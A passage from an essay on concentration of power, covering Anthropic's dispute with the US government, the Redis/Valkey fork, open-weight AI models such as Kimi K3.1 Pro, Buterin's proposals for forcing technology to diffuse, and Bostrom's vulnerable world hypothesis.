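Anthropic has a very capable model that the government wants. Even while the government was telling a court that it couldn't trust the company, officials were keen to work with it on Mythos, a newer model with uses in cybersecurity. Amodei held what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with the White House in April, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. But Anthropic's advantage lasts only while its competitors are behind. An AI company may lose its technical lead in a few months, unlike Valencia's farmers, who kept their local knowledge for centuries.

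The government can overrule the company in several ways. The Department of War can exclude it, the Commerce Department can suspend its models, and Congress can change the law. Courts can overrule the Department of War, but a company has to survive until they do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once", because one valid designation puts contractors at legal risk.

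Leaving Anthropic was easy for the department and not too hard for most of the company's private customers. Contractors had to stop using Claude in their military work. Ordinary Americans had the most at stake in the limit on surveillance, but they were not parties to the contract and cannot leave the reach of their own government.

Anthropic has no army and cannot tax anyone, so it is a long way from ruling. It could come closer if governments and businesses grew so dependent on one model that they couldn't replace it, or if a head of government allied with an AI company instead of fighting it. In 2026, Anthropic's limits did little to harm democratic control or to restrain the Department of War, because the department could use other suppliers. If the government ever has only one capable supplier, that supplier's terms will restrain it much more, and the objection that nobody elected the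 supplier will be much harder to answer.

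## Free software and open-weight AI: the right to copy and leave

A supplier has less power over customers who have a copy of its product and may legally keep using and changing it. The US government could cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 because they reached its models over the internet and had no copies. No order can cut off a program that thousands of people keep on their own machines. Programmers have been giving one another permission to copy and change their work since the 1980s, when Richard Stallman started the free software movement. Some AI companies now publish their models in a similar way.

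### How a licence limits control

By default, copyright forbids copying or changing a program without its owner's permission. A free-software licence gives everyone that permission in advance. People may run the program for any purpose, study its source code (the text that programmers write), change it, and share copies with or without their changes. "Free" refers to these rights, not the price. "Open source" means nearly the same thing, and the non-profit Open Source Initiative decides which licences qualify.

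A permissive licence, such as the BSD licence, requires little more than a credit, so a company can take the code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. A copyleft licence prevents this by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the source code and the same rights. Ordinary copyleft doesn't cover a cloud company that runs a changed program on its own servers, because the company never gives anyone a copy. The Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring people who offer a modified version over a network to publish their modifications under the same licence, as the programming site BestHub explains.

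These rights allow people to fork a project, which means copying it and continuing it independently. The leader of an open project usually decides which changes go into the official version, and may be high-handed about it, but dissatisfied contributors can fork the project under another name. Both sides of a fork keep all the code, whereas only one side could have each building when the Scottish churches quarrelled. Contributors can also leave together, which makes the threat of a fork more serious.

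The threat to fork a project is weaker than it sounds, because the fork can't use the original's name and most users stay with the original. *The Post-Valkey World*, by the developer-focused analyst firm RedMonk, describes forks as a last resort that seldom attracted much attention. Sticking with the original project was nearly always the safe choice. Most forks failed because too few people joined them quickly enough.

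### Redis closes its code and opens it again

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory, where other programs can reach it quickly. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009 under a BSD licence. By March 2024, more than 700 people had contributed to it (Willison, 2024).

On 20 March 2024 the company that ran the project, also called Redis, put all versions from 7.4 onwards under two licences that were more restrictive than before. Redis (2024) complained that the largest cloud companies were profiting from work it had paid for. Most users could carry on as before, but a company selling a competing hosted service would have to reach an agreement with Redis or, under the second licence, publish the code of its entire service, including the monitoring and backup software. Redis acknowledged that its program was no longer open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it.

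The BSD licence let Redis put new terms on future versions without asking its hundreds of contributors, but it also let others build on the versions already released, which Redis couldn't take back. Eight days after the change, the Linux Foundation (2024), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that former Redis contributors would continue from version 7.2.4 under the name Valkey.

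Redis became open source again on 1 May 2025, when it added the AGPL as an option from version 8. By the accounts of people involved, the fork was only part of the reason. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025), the company's chief executive, counted the fork as a success. He wrote that the earlier restrictive licence had "achieved our goal", since Amazon and Google now had to maintain their own version. He regretted only the harm to the company's relations with its community. Sanfilippo, who had returned to Redis in November 2024 and blogs as antirez, recalled that many colleagues had preferred the AGPL all along. In his view, the restrictive licence had "failed to be accepted by the community".

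Neither man mentioned losing users to Valkey, but the fork probably made the community's disapproval more damaging to Redis. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) reports that Linux distributions, the collections of software through which many developers first come across a program, had been replacing Redis with Valkey.

Redis also kept some advantages. It can copy improvements from Valkey, which still uses the BSD licence, but Valkey can't copy new Redis code without accepting the AGPL's conditions. Since 2024 Redis has also required outside contributors to sign an agreement with the company, and such agreements often let a company change the licence later. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, told The Stack that Redis was apparently back to open source "and we wonder how long for".

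### The companies behind Valkey

Valkey did better than most forks largely because of who joined it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap supported it from the first day. Less than three weeks later, the Linux Foundation's *Valkey Community Announces Release Candidate Amid Growing Support* (2024) listed Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Verizon as new supporters. Madelyn Olson, one of Valkey's creators, had helped maintain Redis while working as an engineer at AWS. Another fork, Redict, had appeared slightly earlier, according to FOSS Force. It came from the code-hosting service SourceHut and had no comparable group of companies behind it.

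Even one very large backer may not be enough for a fork to displace the original program. In 2021 AWS forked the search program Elasticsearch after its owner, Elastic, changed the licence. RedMonk found that the fork, OpenSearch, had substantial use but had barely reduced Elasticsearch's popularity. It thought the most important reason might be that AWS hadn't persuaded any of its big competitors to commit to OpenSearch.

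RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) reports that developers changed Valkey slightly more often than Redis in all but two months of 2025, and that Valkey's contributors came from more organisations. Amazon employed 30 of the contributors whose employers RedMonk could identify, and Google, Alibaba and ByteDance each employed at least three. Amazon and Google are RedMonk's clients, and the counts don't measure how many people use either program, but the counts show that Valkey hasn't faded as most forks do.

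AWS openly said it had "a large business interest" in the fork. It sells hosted versions of the database, and Valkey let it offer new ones without negotiating with Redis. Ordinary users kept a permissively licensed database because they wanted the same thing as some of the world's largest companies. If Redis had aimed its restrictions at hospitals or universities, the legal right to fork would have been the same, but it's hard to see who would have paid thirty engineers to exercise it.

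This is a mild case of the dual role of large organisations. The fork limited what Redis, a fairly small company, could do to its users, but it also helped much bigger companies that Redis had accused of taking more than they gave. Amazon can't withdraw the code Valkey has already published, but it could move its engineers to other work, and the remaining contributors might struggle to replace them.

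RedMonk thinks that because of Valkey, the fork of Redis, other companies now have to consider the risk of a serious fork before they change their licences. Before that, investors had begun asking the founders of open-source companies when they would abandon their open licences. RedMonk adds that Redis was easier to fork than some projects because it had so many outside contributors, so a company that writes nearly all its own code has less to fear.

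### Who runs open communities

The right to leave a project doesn't give anyone a say in how it runs. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", under which large membership organisations come to be controlled by a few leaders, whose interests then drift from those of the members. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this idea on wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. They analysed every edit made between 2004 and April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia to see what administrators did as the number of contributors grew.

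Shaw and Hill found that larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds fell by 19 per cent with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, or about 2.7 times as many people if the logarithm is natural. A 1 per cent rise in the number of accounts went with a 3 per cent rise in administrative edits by administrators, after allowing for the total amount of administrative editing. Administrators also reversed 5 per cent more edits by experienced contributors, after allowing for how much those contributors edited.

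The reversals are the most worrying result, because experienced editors are less likely than newcomers to be vandals or make beginners' mistakes. But administrators weren't necessarily acting selfishly, since a bigger wiki may just have more rules to break. The results are also averages, and some wikis were much more democratic than others. Shaw and Hill left the reasons to future research.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, try to prevent such control by putting their voting rules into software. Members hold tokens that usually carry one vote each. When they approve a proposal, programs on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls) can move the group's money automatically. *Slaying the Dragon*, a research review by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues (2025), which found that voters holding more than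 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. Kitzler and colleagues (2024) examined 872 DAOs and found that in 7.54 per cent of them, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters alone.

Much of this follows from selling votes. A DAO with one vote per token works much like a shareholders' meeting, so anyone with enough money can buy control. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy collected enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal to send part of its reserves to a vault under the trader's control. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could raise turnout by voting on behalf of busy members. That might help where small holders together own more tokens than large ones, but it wouldn't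 change who owns the tokens.

### What an open-weight release contains

An AI model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it acquires during training, and an open-weight model is one whose developer publishes them. At the start of November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what such a release offers and what it leaves out:

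- Moonshot published about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion at a time. With an earlier version, Kimi K3, it also published a technical report and some of the software behind the training, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
- Developers usually keep their training data and methods to themselves, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* points out. Without these, outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what went into it.
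- Other people may run the model, train it further for their own purposes and pass on the result. They can do this without sending their data to Moonshot, and Moonshot can't switch off their copies.
- They still need expensive hardware. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes a server with about eight specialised Nvidia chips. Training a successor would take far more.

The right to study is weaker for open-weight models than for ordinary software. A programmer can read source code and see why a program rejects a password, but nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. Users do have the right to change the model, though this mostly means adjusting what Moonshot has already built.

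RedMonk (2026) separates merely open-weight models from those with a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Redis wanted something similar from cloud companies in 2024, and those companies made Valkey, a fork of Redis, viable. A fork of Kimi would have to find other kinds of backers or get Moonshot's permission for companies like these to support it.

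It would also need computing power. Valkey's developers could continue Redis with ordinary computers and their knowledge of the code. People who fork Kimi can keep K3.1 Pro for as long as they like, but without many chips they can't build its successor, and their copy will soon be out of date. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

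### How far open models lag behind

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity higher, at six to seven months as of October, and lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute had estimated a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months.

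*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how a model will handle a new problem.

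Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's estimates, and its results are uneven. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of command-line computer work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4 per cent, far behind GPT-6 Astra at 65.8. It came first among open models and thirteenth overall in a ranking based on real users' tasks. These comparisons exclude models that the leading companies use internally but haven't released.

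Chinese companies publish most of the best open models in late 2026. They include Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Tencent has promised to publish the weights of its new model, Hy4. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in July that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face. The newsletter Interconnects describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" on a few of them.

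### The dispute over release

Supporters of open weights want to spread control of the technology, so that more people can inspect, change and run it. Millions of people use closed chatbots but can do none of these things. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' records on site, adapt the model to local needs and retest it, without worrying that the supplier will change it overnight. It can also ignore a withdrawal order. Developers running Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, on their own servers would have had no interruption when Anthropic withdrew its models in June.

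The same independence also protects people who want to do harm. The company behind a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and suspend suspicious accounts, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards. Epoch's researchers measured part of this danger in October. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before the updated version reaches users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from those fixes and produced working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would help, but many programs have fewer maintainers than Firefox.

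Developers can make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. On one of Moonshot's own tests, the published model solved 81 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. This is a modest reduction, and people with enough computing power may be able to restore some of the missing ability through further training.

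Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones probably does more for safety at present. It gives defenders some months to find and repair flaws with better tools than most attackers have. Developers can't recall a model's weights once they publish them, which is a good reason to test the model thoroughly first and hold it back for a while if the results are bad. This doesn't justify never publishing, because a few companies would then permanently decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

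Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to open weights on broader grounds. Krywko quotes his warning that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI makes its money from closed models, but Moonshot also has commercial reasons for publishing K3. Krywko points out that doing so lets the model spread through other companies' computers when Moonshot doesn't have enough of its own.

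New open models therefore depend on a few companies, which can stop publishing weights if they no longer find it worthwhile. In July Alibaba announced that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8. Its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, appeared in November as a preview for subscribers only, and OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that Alibaba disclosed no plan to open it. If several Chinese developers made the same choice, or if the Chinese government told them to, people who rely on open models would keep the ones they had downloaded but fall further behind the newest models each month.

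### Giving up the power to refuse

Governments need open software and the skill of its maintainers, but the maintainers can't withhold the code from a ruler they dislike, because a free licence lets anyone run the program for any purpose. A secret police force may use Valkey on the same terms as a public library. Anthropic could at least make the Department of War look for another supplier, but once a company has published a model's weights, a military can remove any limits it doesn't want without a negotiation, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. An open licence mainly protects users from their supplier, and gives much less protection to citizens whose government is a user.

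Courts can enforce a licence, and governments can forbid companies to publish a model or sell access to it, but destroying every existing copy is close to impossible. Controlling chips is much easier, because a model of Kimi's size needs machines that few people own. Chip controls would affect smaller models less, since some can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the best of these matched the leading models from a year or less before.

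Members of these communities have an unusually strong right to leave, since they can copy everything except the name. Leaving is easy for someone who wants to keep running an old version. Continuing to improve a large program is much harder, and almost no one can afford to do so for a leading AI model.

Volunteers who give away their work are unlikely to become rulers. The companies that pay the engineers or own the chips are better placed to do so. Amazon already sells computing to much of the world, and its influence over Valkey adds only slightly to its power. An AI company whose open model became the standard would have a larger opportunity. It could wait until businesses and governments had built their systems around that model, then keep the next one closed.

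## Vitalik Buterin's proposal to force the spread of technology

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power* that societies should make technology spread, by law where necessary, so that no company or government gets too far ahead of everyone else. He doesn't want to rely on companies to publish their AI models voluntarily, since they can stop whenever it suits them.

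### Big government, big business and big mob

Buterin starts from three common fears. A big government can use force against its citizens, a big business can exploit its customers and buy political influence, and a big mob can turn on someone with no leader to call it off. But people depend on governments, companies and popular movements for much of what they value, so he wants to limit their power without making them useless.

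Size used to make states and organisations harder to run, because distance made remote places hard to govern and coordinating many people took much of a large organisation's effort. These limits didn't protect everyone. The slow post between London and Calcutta weakened Parliament's control over India but left Bengal to the East India Company. Still, nobody could run everything centrally, and Buterin thinks modern communications and automation are making that easier to attempt.

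Knowledge also used to spread because employees took it to rivals, and because anyone who bought a machine could take it apart and learn how to build another. Someone who uses a closed chatbot or social network today learns almost nothing about how to build one. Buterin objects that such products let many people use a technology without giving them control over it. This matters more where there are economies of scale, because an organisation with twice its rival's resources may make more than twice the progress.

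### How much diffusion is enough

A simple model shows why leaks matter so much. It is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from Buterin.

Suppose a leader has *r* times the resources of a follower. The follower grows by a fraction *g* each year and the leader by *g + a*. The follower also gains a fraction *d* of the gap between them, by copying what the leader does or hiring people who know how to do it. Next year's ratio is then

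*r(1 + g + a) / (1 + g + d(r − 1))*

The ratio stops changing when the leader's extra growth equals the follower's gain from copying, which happens when *a = d(r − 1)*. It therefore settles at

*r = 1 + a/d*

If *d* and *a* are both 1 per cent, the leader ends up with twice the follower's resources. If *a* rises to 10 per cent, the leader ends up with 11 times as much. To bring the ratio back to 2, the follower would have to gain 10 per cent of the gap each year instead of 1 per cent. With no diffusion, the ratio grows without limit, however small the leader's advantage.

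With *a* at 10 per cent, *d* at 1 per cent and no other growth, a leader who starts with twice the follower's resources takes about 36 years to reach ten times as much. A legislature would have plenty of time to respond, but it would have less if the technology improved much faster.

Economies of scale make the outcome more extreme, because the leader's advantage then grows with its lead. If *a = c(r − 1)*, where *c* measures how strongly size helps, the follower eventually catches up when *d* is larger than *c* and falls behind without limit when *d* is smaller. A law that slightly increases diffusion might therefore change very little, or it might let the follower catch up, depending on whether it raises *d* above *c*.

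Buterin made a similar point without the algebra in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI system grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. He was most worried about a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplied someone's computing power by 100, because whoever made it might find all the other improvements before anyone else could copy the first.

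The model leaves out sudden leaps, wars and regulators. It also leaves out alliances, although ten followers who work together can match a leader with ten times the resources of each. It assumes that organisations don't get clumsier as they grow and that *a*, *d* and *g* are independent, but forcing a company to share its discoveries may give it less reason to make them.

### Ways to make technology spread

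The European Union's rules on chargers are a modest example of a standards mandate. Since the end of 2024, phones and many other small devices sold there have had to use the same charging socket, USB-C. Apple had used its own connector on iPhones for years and gave it up in 2023. A mandate like this lets customers change brands without replacing their accessories, and lets small companies make accessories that work with every brand, but it doesn't spread the knowledge needed to make the phones themselves.

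Limits on non-compete agreements spread knowledge more directly. These agreements forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. When people can move freely, they take tacit knowledge with them, the unwritten know-how that published patents and papers leave out. California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas stopped the rule before it took effect. Limiting non-competes may spread less knowledge as AI does more of a company's work, because an AI system can't resign and join a rival.

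Buterin also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with the tax falling to zero for companies that share their technology. A maker of medical scanners, for example, could either publish its designs or pay the tax. The EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions from producing their goods, has a similar structure. Copyleft licences already require sharing, but only from people who choose to build on copyleft code.

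Adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow, means connecting a new product to an existing one without its owner's permission. Makers of cheap ink cartridges do this with other companies' printers. A programmer could do it with a social network by writing an app that shows people their friends' posts in a different order and without advertisements. Users could then avoid the company's choices about what they see without losing touch with their friends. In the United States, a 1998 law against breaking digital locks makes some of this illegal even when nobody copies a film or a song.

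Software that sits between people and the services they use can also protect those people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described a cryptocurrency wallet called Rabby that warns users before they send money to a new address and shows them what a transaction will probably do. He wants AI assistants to offer this kind of protection more widely. Because a website's operator has little reason to protect visitors from its own site, the assistants would have to come from companies that make money by keeping users satisfied.

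### Cooperation without a merger

Followers can also close a gap by working together. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without having to become alike or accept a common boss. They call this approach Plurality. Buterin draws on it because a group that can act only by giving someone control over it has replaced one large power with another.

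In 2024 Tang's ministry used this approach against fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked images of famous people. It sent text messages to a random sample of 200,000 people, and several hundred of the volunteers discussed the problem in small online groups. They supported making platforms pay for losses from scams in unverified advertisements, and Taiwan passed a law along these lines that summer. The discussions helped turn vague public anger into a specific rule without a censor deciding what was true. But the ministry chose the question and the legislature still had to act, so the discussions only supplemented the government's work.

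Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, and it searches for agreement automatically. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that its algorithm estimates each note's helpfulness and political leaning, along with each user's political leaning and general friendliness to notes. It fits these estimates to everyone's votes. If mostly left-wing users like a note, the algorithm attributes their support to shared politics. If users of every leaning like it, the note gets a high helpfulness score and appears under the post. One successful note corrected a claim of more than 1,000 Covid deaths a day, which had used a monthly figure. The method works best on factual errors like this, and people with opposing interests may agree on very little else.

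### Lido: large but divided

Buterin thinks some organisations can grow large without becoming dangerous if no single person or group controls them. His example is Lido, which pools deposits on Ethereum. People who help confirm Ethereum's transactions must stake some of its currency, ether, which means locking it up as security that they can lose if they cheat. Anyone with more than a third of the staked ether could prevent the network from finalising transactions, and anyone with two-thirds could decide what it finalised. Lido collects ether from people who don't want to run the computers themselves, and in late 2025 it had about 24 per cent of all staked ether.

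A single company with that share would alarm most Ethereum users. Buterin considers Lido much less worrying because dozens of separate operators run its computers and its depositors can resist its managers. Holders of Lido's governing token vote on decisions, but depositors hold a different token. Depositors can delay a decision by locking up 1 per cent of the pool in protest. If they lock up 10 per cent, nothing goes ahead until they have had the chance to withdraw their money. Unlike the followers in the experiment with AI agents, Lido's depositors can threaten to leave together.

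These protections are incomplete. Holders of the governing token approve many of the operators, and a few large holders usually have most of the voting power in such organisations. The operators could also share a software fault or receive orders from the same government. Buterin doesn't want Lido to hold most of Ethereum's stake. A pool that can stall the network controls something every user needs, and fewer than 10 per cent of its depositors might notice a bad decision in time.

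Dividing control of an AI company in the same way would be harder, because the company needs to keep its models secret and train them in a few very large data centres. But Buterin has started to argue for something similar. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he favours splitting models' weights, presumably so that nobody can run a model without others' consent.

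### Who could force companies to share

A government that can force the world's richest companies to give up their secrets has enough power to be dangerous, but Buterin's remedies require very different amounts of power. When a court declines to enforce a non-compete agreement, or a legislature repeals a ban on breaking digital locks, the state does less than before, and neither step creates an agency that someone could capture. A standards mandate requires more, because officials must choose a technology and notice when it goes out of date.

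The tax needs the most discretion, because officials have to decide how proprietary each product is. If an AI company published a model's weights but kept its training data secret, they would have to decide whether it should pay half the tax or none. A government could use this discretion to tax companies that had criticised it more heavily than its friends. After the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic, this doesn't seem far-fetched. Any such tax should at least have published criteria and a right of appeal.

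The best enforcer may be a large market that is behind in the technology. The EU could impose its charger rule because phone makers wanted to sell to its 450 million people. The EU also has no leading AI company to protect, and it would gain from wider access to AI. But such an enforcer will also have its own interests. China long pressed foreign companies to share technology with local partners in exchange for market access, which helped create large Chinese companies. A world with two giants still isn't very pluralist, though it is less centralised than a world with one.

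Governments will also be reluctant to share what they hold. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, observed that AI safety rules would by default exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. A law on sharing would probably have the same exemption. It could then weaken private companies without reducing the state's lead over everyone else, which is the wrong result for anyone whose greatest fear is big government.

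### Paying for inventions that everyone can copy

Companies invent partly because they expect to profit from being the only seller for a while. If competitors can copy a drug or a chip as soon as it appears, investors may not pay for the next one. Redis restricted its code in 2024 for a similar reason. Companies also keep some inventions secret because legal protection is weak, so weakening patents could lead them to publish less.

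The loss depends on the remedy. California has remained one of the world's most inventive places without enforceable non-competes, which suggests letting people change jobs does little harm, though California has many other advantages. Requiring a common charger probably did little to weaken Apple's incentive to design better phones. Having to publish the complete method for training a leading AI model would be a much larger loss, especially when the computing alone costs billions of dollars. A tax handles this better than an outright order, because a company with a very valuable secret can pay to keep it.

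Buterin admits that avoiding central control gets in the way of many ordinary business models, and he wants public funding to fill the gap. He has worked on quadratic funding, which uses a common pot to top up small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people giving $1 each can direct $10,000 to a project, while one person giving $100 directs only $100. He concedes that this turns into a popularity contest and neglects unglamorous software that other programs rely on. His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors to compare pairs of projects and uses competing AI models to fill in the remaining comparisons. Neither scheme has funded anything on the scale of a new vaccine or a leading AI model, and Buterin notes that the leading projects in vaccines and medical hardware are still proprietary.

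### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies may be too dangerous to spread at all. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal.

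Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

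The danger from spreading technology comes from the few people who would use a weapon capable of destroying a city, whatever happened to them as a result. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people would do so, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. Deterring or persuading most of them would not be enough, and faster diffusion would give them the weapon sooner.

Bostrom thinks that only far more effective policing and global governance could protect against such inventions in general. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts officials. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to show that there was a better way. He leaves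 open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the risk.

Concentrating power doesn't remove every danger he describes. In one of his scenarios, a few states have weapons that give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Disarming private citizens would not prevent a war between those states, and stronger control at home might make them better at fighting one. In his analysis, reliably preventing such a war would require an authority able to overrule the states, which would be the most centralised power in history.

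### Favouring defence

Buterin proposes d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It rests on his view, set out in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking alone won't lead to the right direction. Under d/acc, people would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and choose protections that don't put a central authority in charge. Bostrom also supports developing protective technology first, but doubts that it is enough, because for some weapons an adequate defence may be much harder to invent, or may not exist.

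Defence is politically preferable because where attack is easy, people have to accept a protector, who may never give up the role. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent among much stronger neighbours, and a technology that made every town as easy to defend as an Alpine valley would do more for a pluralist order than most constitutions.

Software is the most promising case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagined a publicly available AI that could find every bug. Developers would run it before releasing their programs, so attackers would have no bugs left to find. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people can change a faulty program almost at once but can't rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. Buterin has since said he would bet about 90 per cent of his wealth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrencies, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte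 que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*.

Attackers may still do a lot of damage before defenders finish. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that AI has become very good at both finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, but the security company Aisle reproduced the published results with smaller and cheaper models. Such models help criminals as well as small organisations that want to check their own software. A hospital gains little from finding bugs in a 15-year-old program that nobody maintains.

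Biological defence is less certain. Better ventilation, ultraviolet light, sewage monitoring and quickly made vaccines would help against many diseases, including new ones, and they don't require watching what people do. Buterin described an engineered disease that each patient passes on to 18 others, and suggested that air filtering might reduce this to nine. An outbreak only shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so vaccines, masks and staying at home would have to reduce the number further. He also accepted that attackers might design something these measures couldn't stop. Against nuclear weapons, defence mostly means surviving the aftermath, for example with local food and power supplies.

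Time is the other weakness. Buterin said the most compelling criticism of d/acc was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before anyone had rebuilt the world's ventilation and software. He offered two stopgaps:

- The first is legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. This would give every company with an insecure data centre or laboratory a reason to fix it.
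- The second is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week, and the approval would cover every chip or none.

The chip scheme avoids favouring one country and would exempt consumer devices. But each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would give each a great deal of power under a proposal meant to decentralise it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin had warned that many people would try to seize any system able to stop AI development and use it for their own ends. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so a pause is useful only if defences improve in the meantime.

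Buterin remains suspicious of more centralised plans. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports his worry that well-funded political campaigns for AI safety could produce "both authoritarian and fragile" results. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) says that in December 2026 he also criticised Plan C, a proposal for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead in AI. Companies that distrust one another would have good reason to race for that lead, and the public would have to hope that the winner deserved it.

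So d/acc answers Bostrom well where defenders can find and repair weaknesses as easily as attackers can exploit them. It gives partial protection against disease, and very little against a weapon that has no defence. The spread of the most dangerous abilities has to be delayed, and even Buterin now accepts this in practice. In October 2026 he supported Moonshot's decision to leave advanced hacking skills out of its open model's training, because defenders needed time to check old code. iProUP reports that an earlier version, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent on a test of attacking software, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading closed American models.

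Buterin distinguishes between limiting what a model can do and limiting who may use it. He considers the second much worse, because it could create classes of citizens with different access to AI by nationality and credentials. Limiting the model is a sensible rule for a pluralist, since it delays a dangerous ability without giving anyone a privileged position. But the closed models in that comparison already had the ability, and their owners decide who may use it. Moonshot's restraint was also voluntary, and one less careful developer could undo it by publishing a model with those skills left in.

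## Whether AI removes the limits on how large organisations can grow

Buterin wants to force technology to spread partly because he thinks large organisations are losing their old disadvantages. Economists have studied two of these closely. The people at the top don't know enough to make every decision well, and coordinating everyone else takes more effort as an organisation grows. These limits have helped to keep power divided even where the law did not, though nobody designed them to protect freedom.

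### What the centre doesn't know

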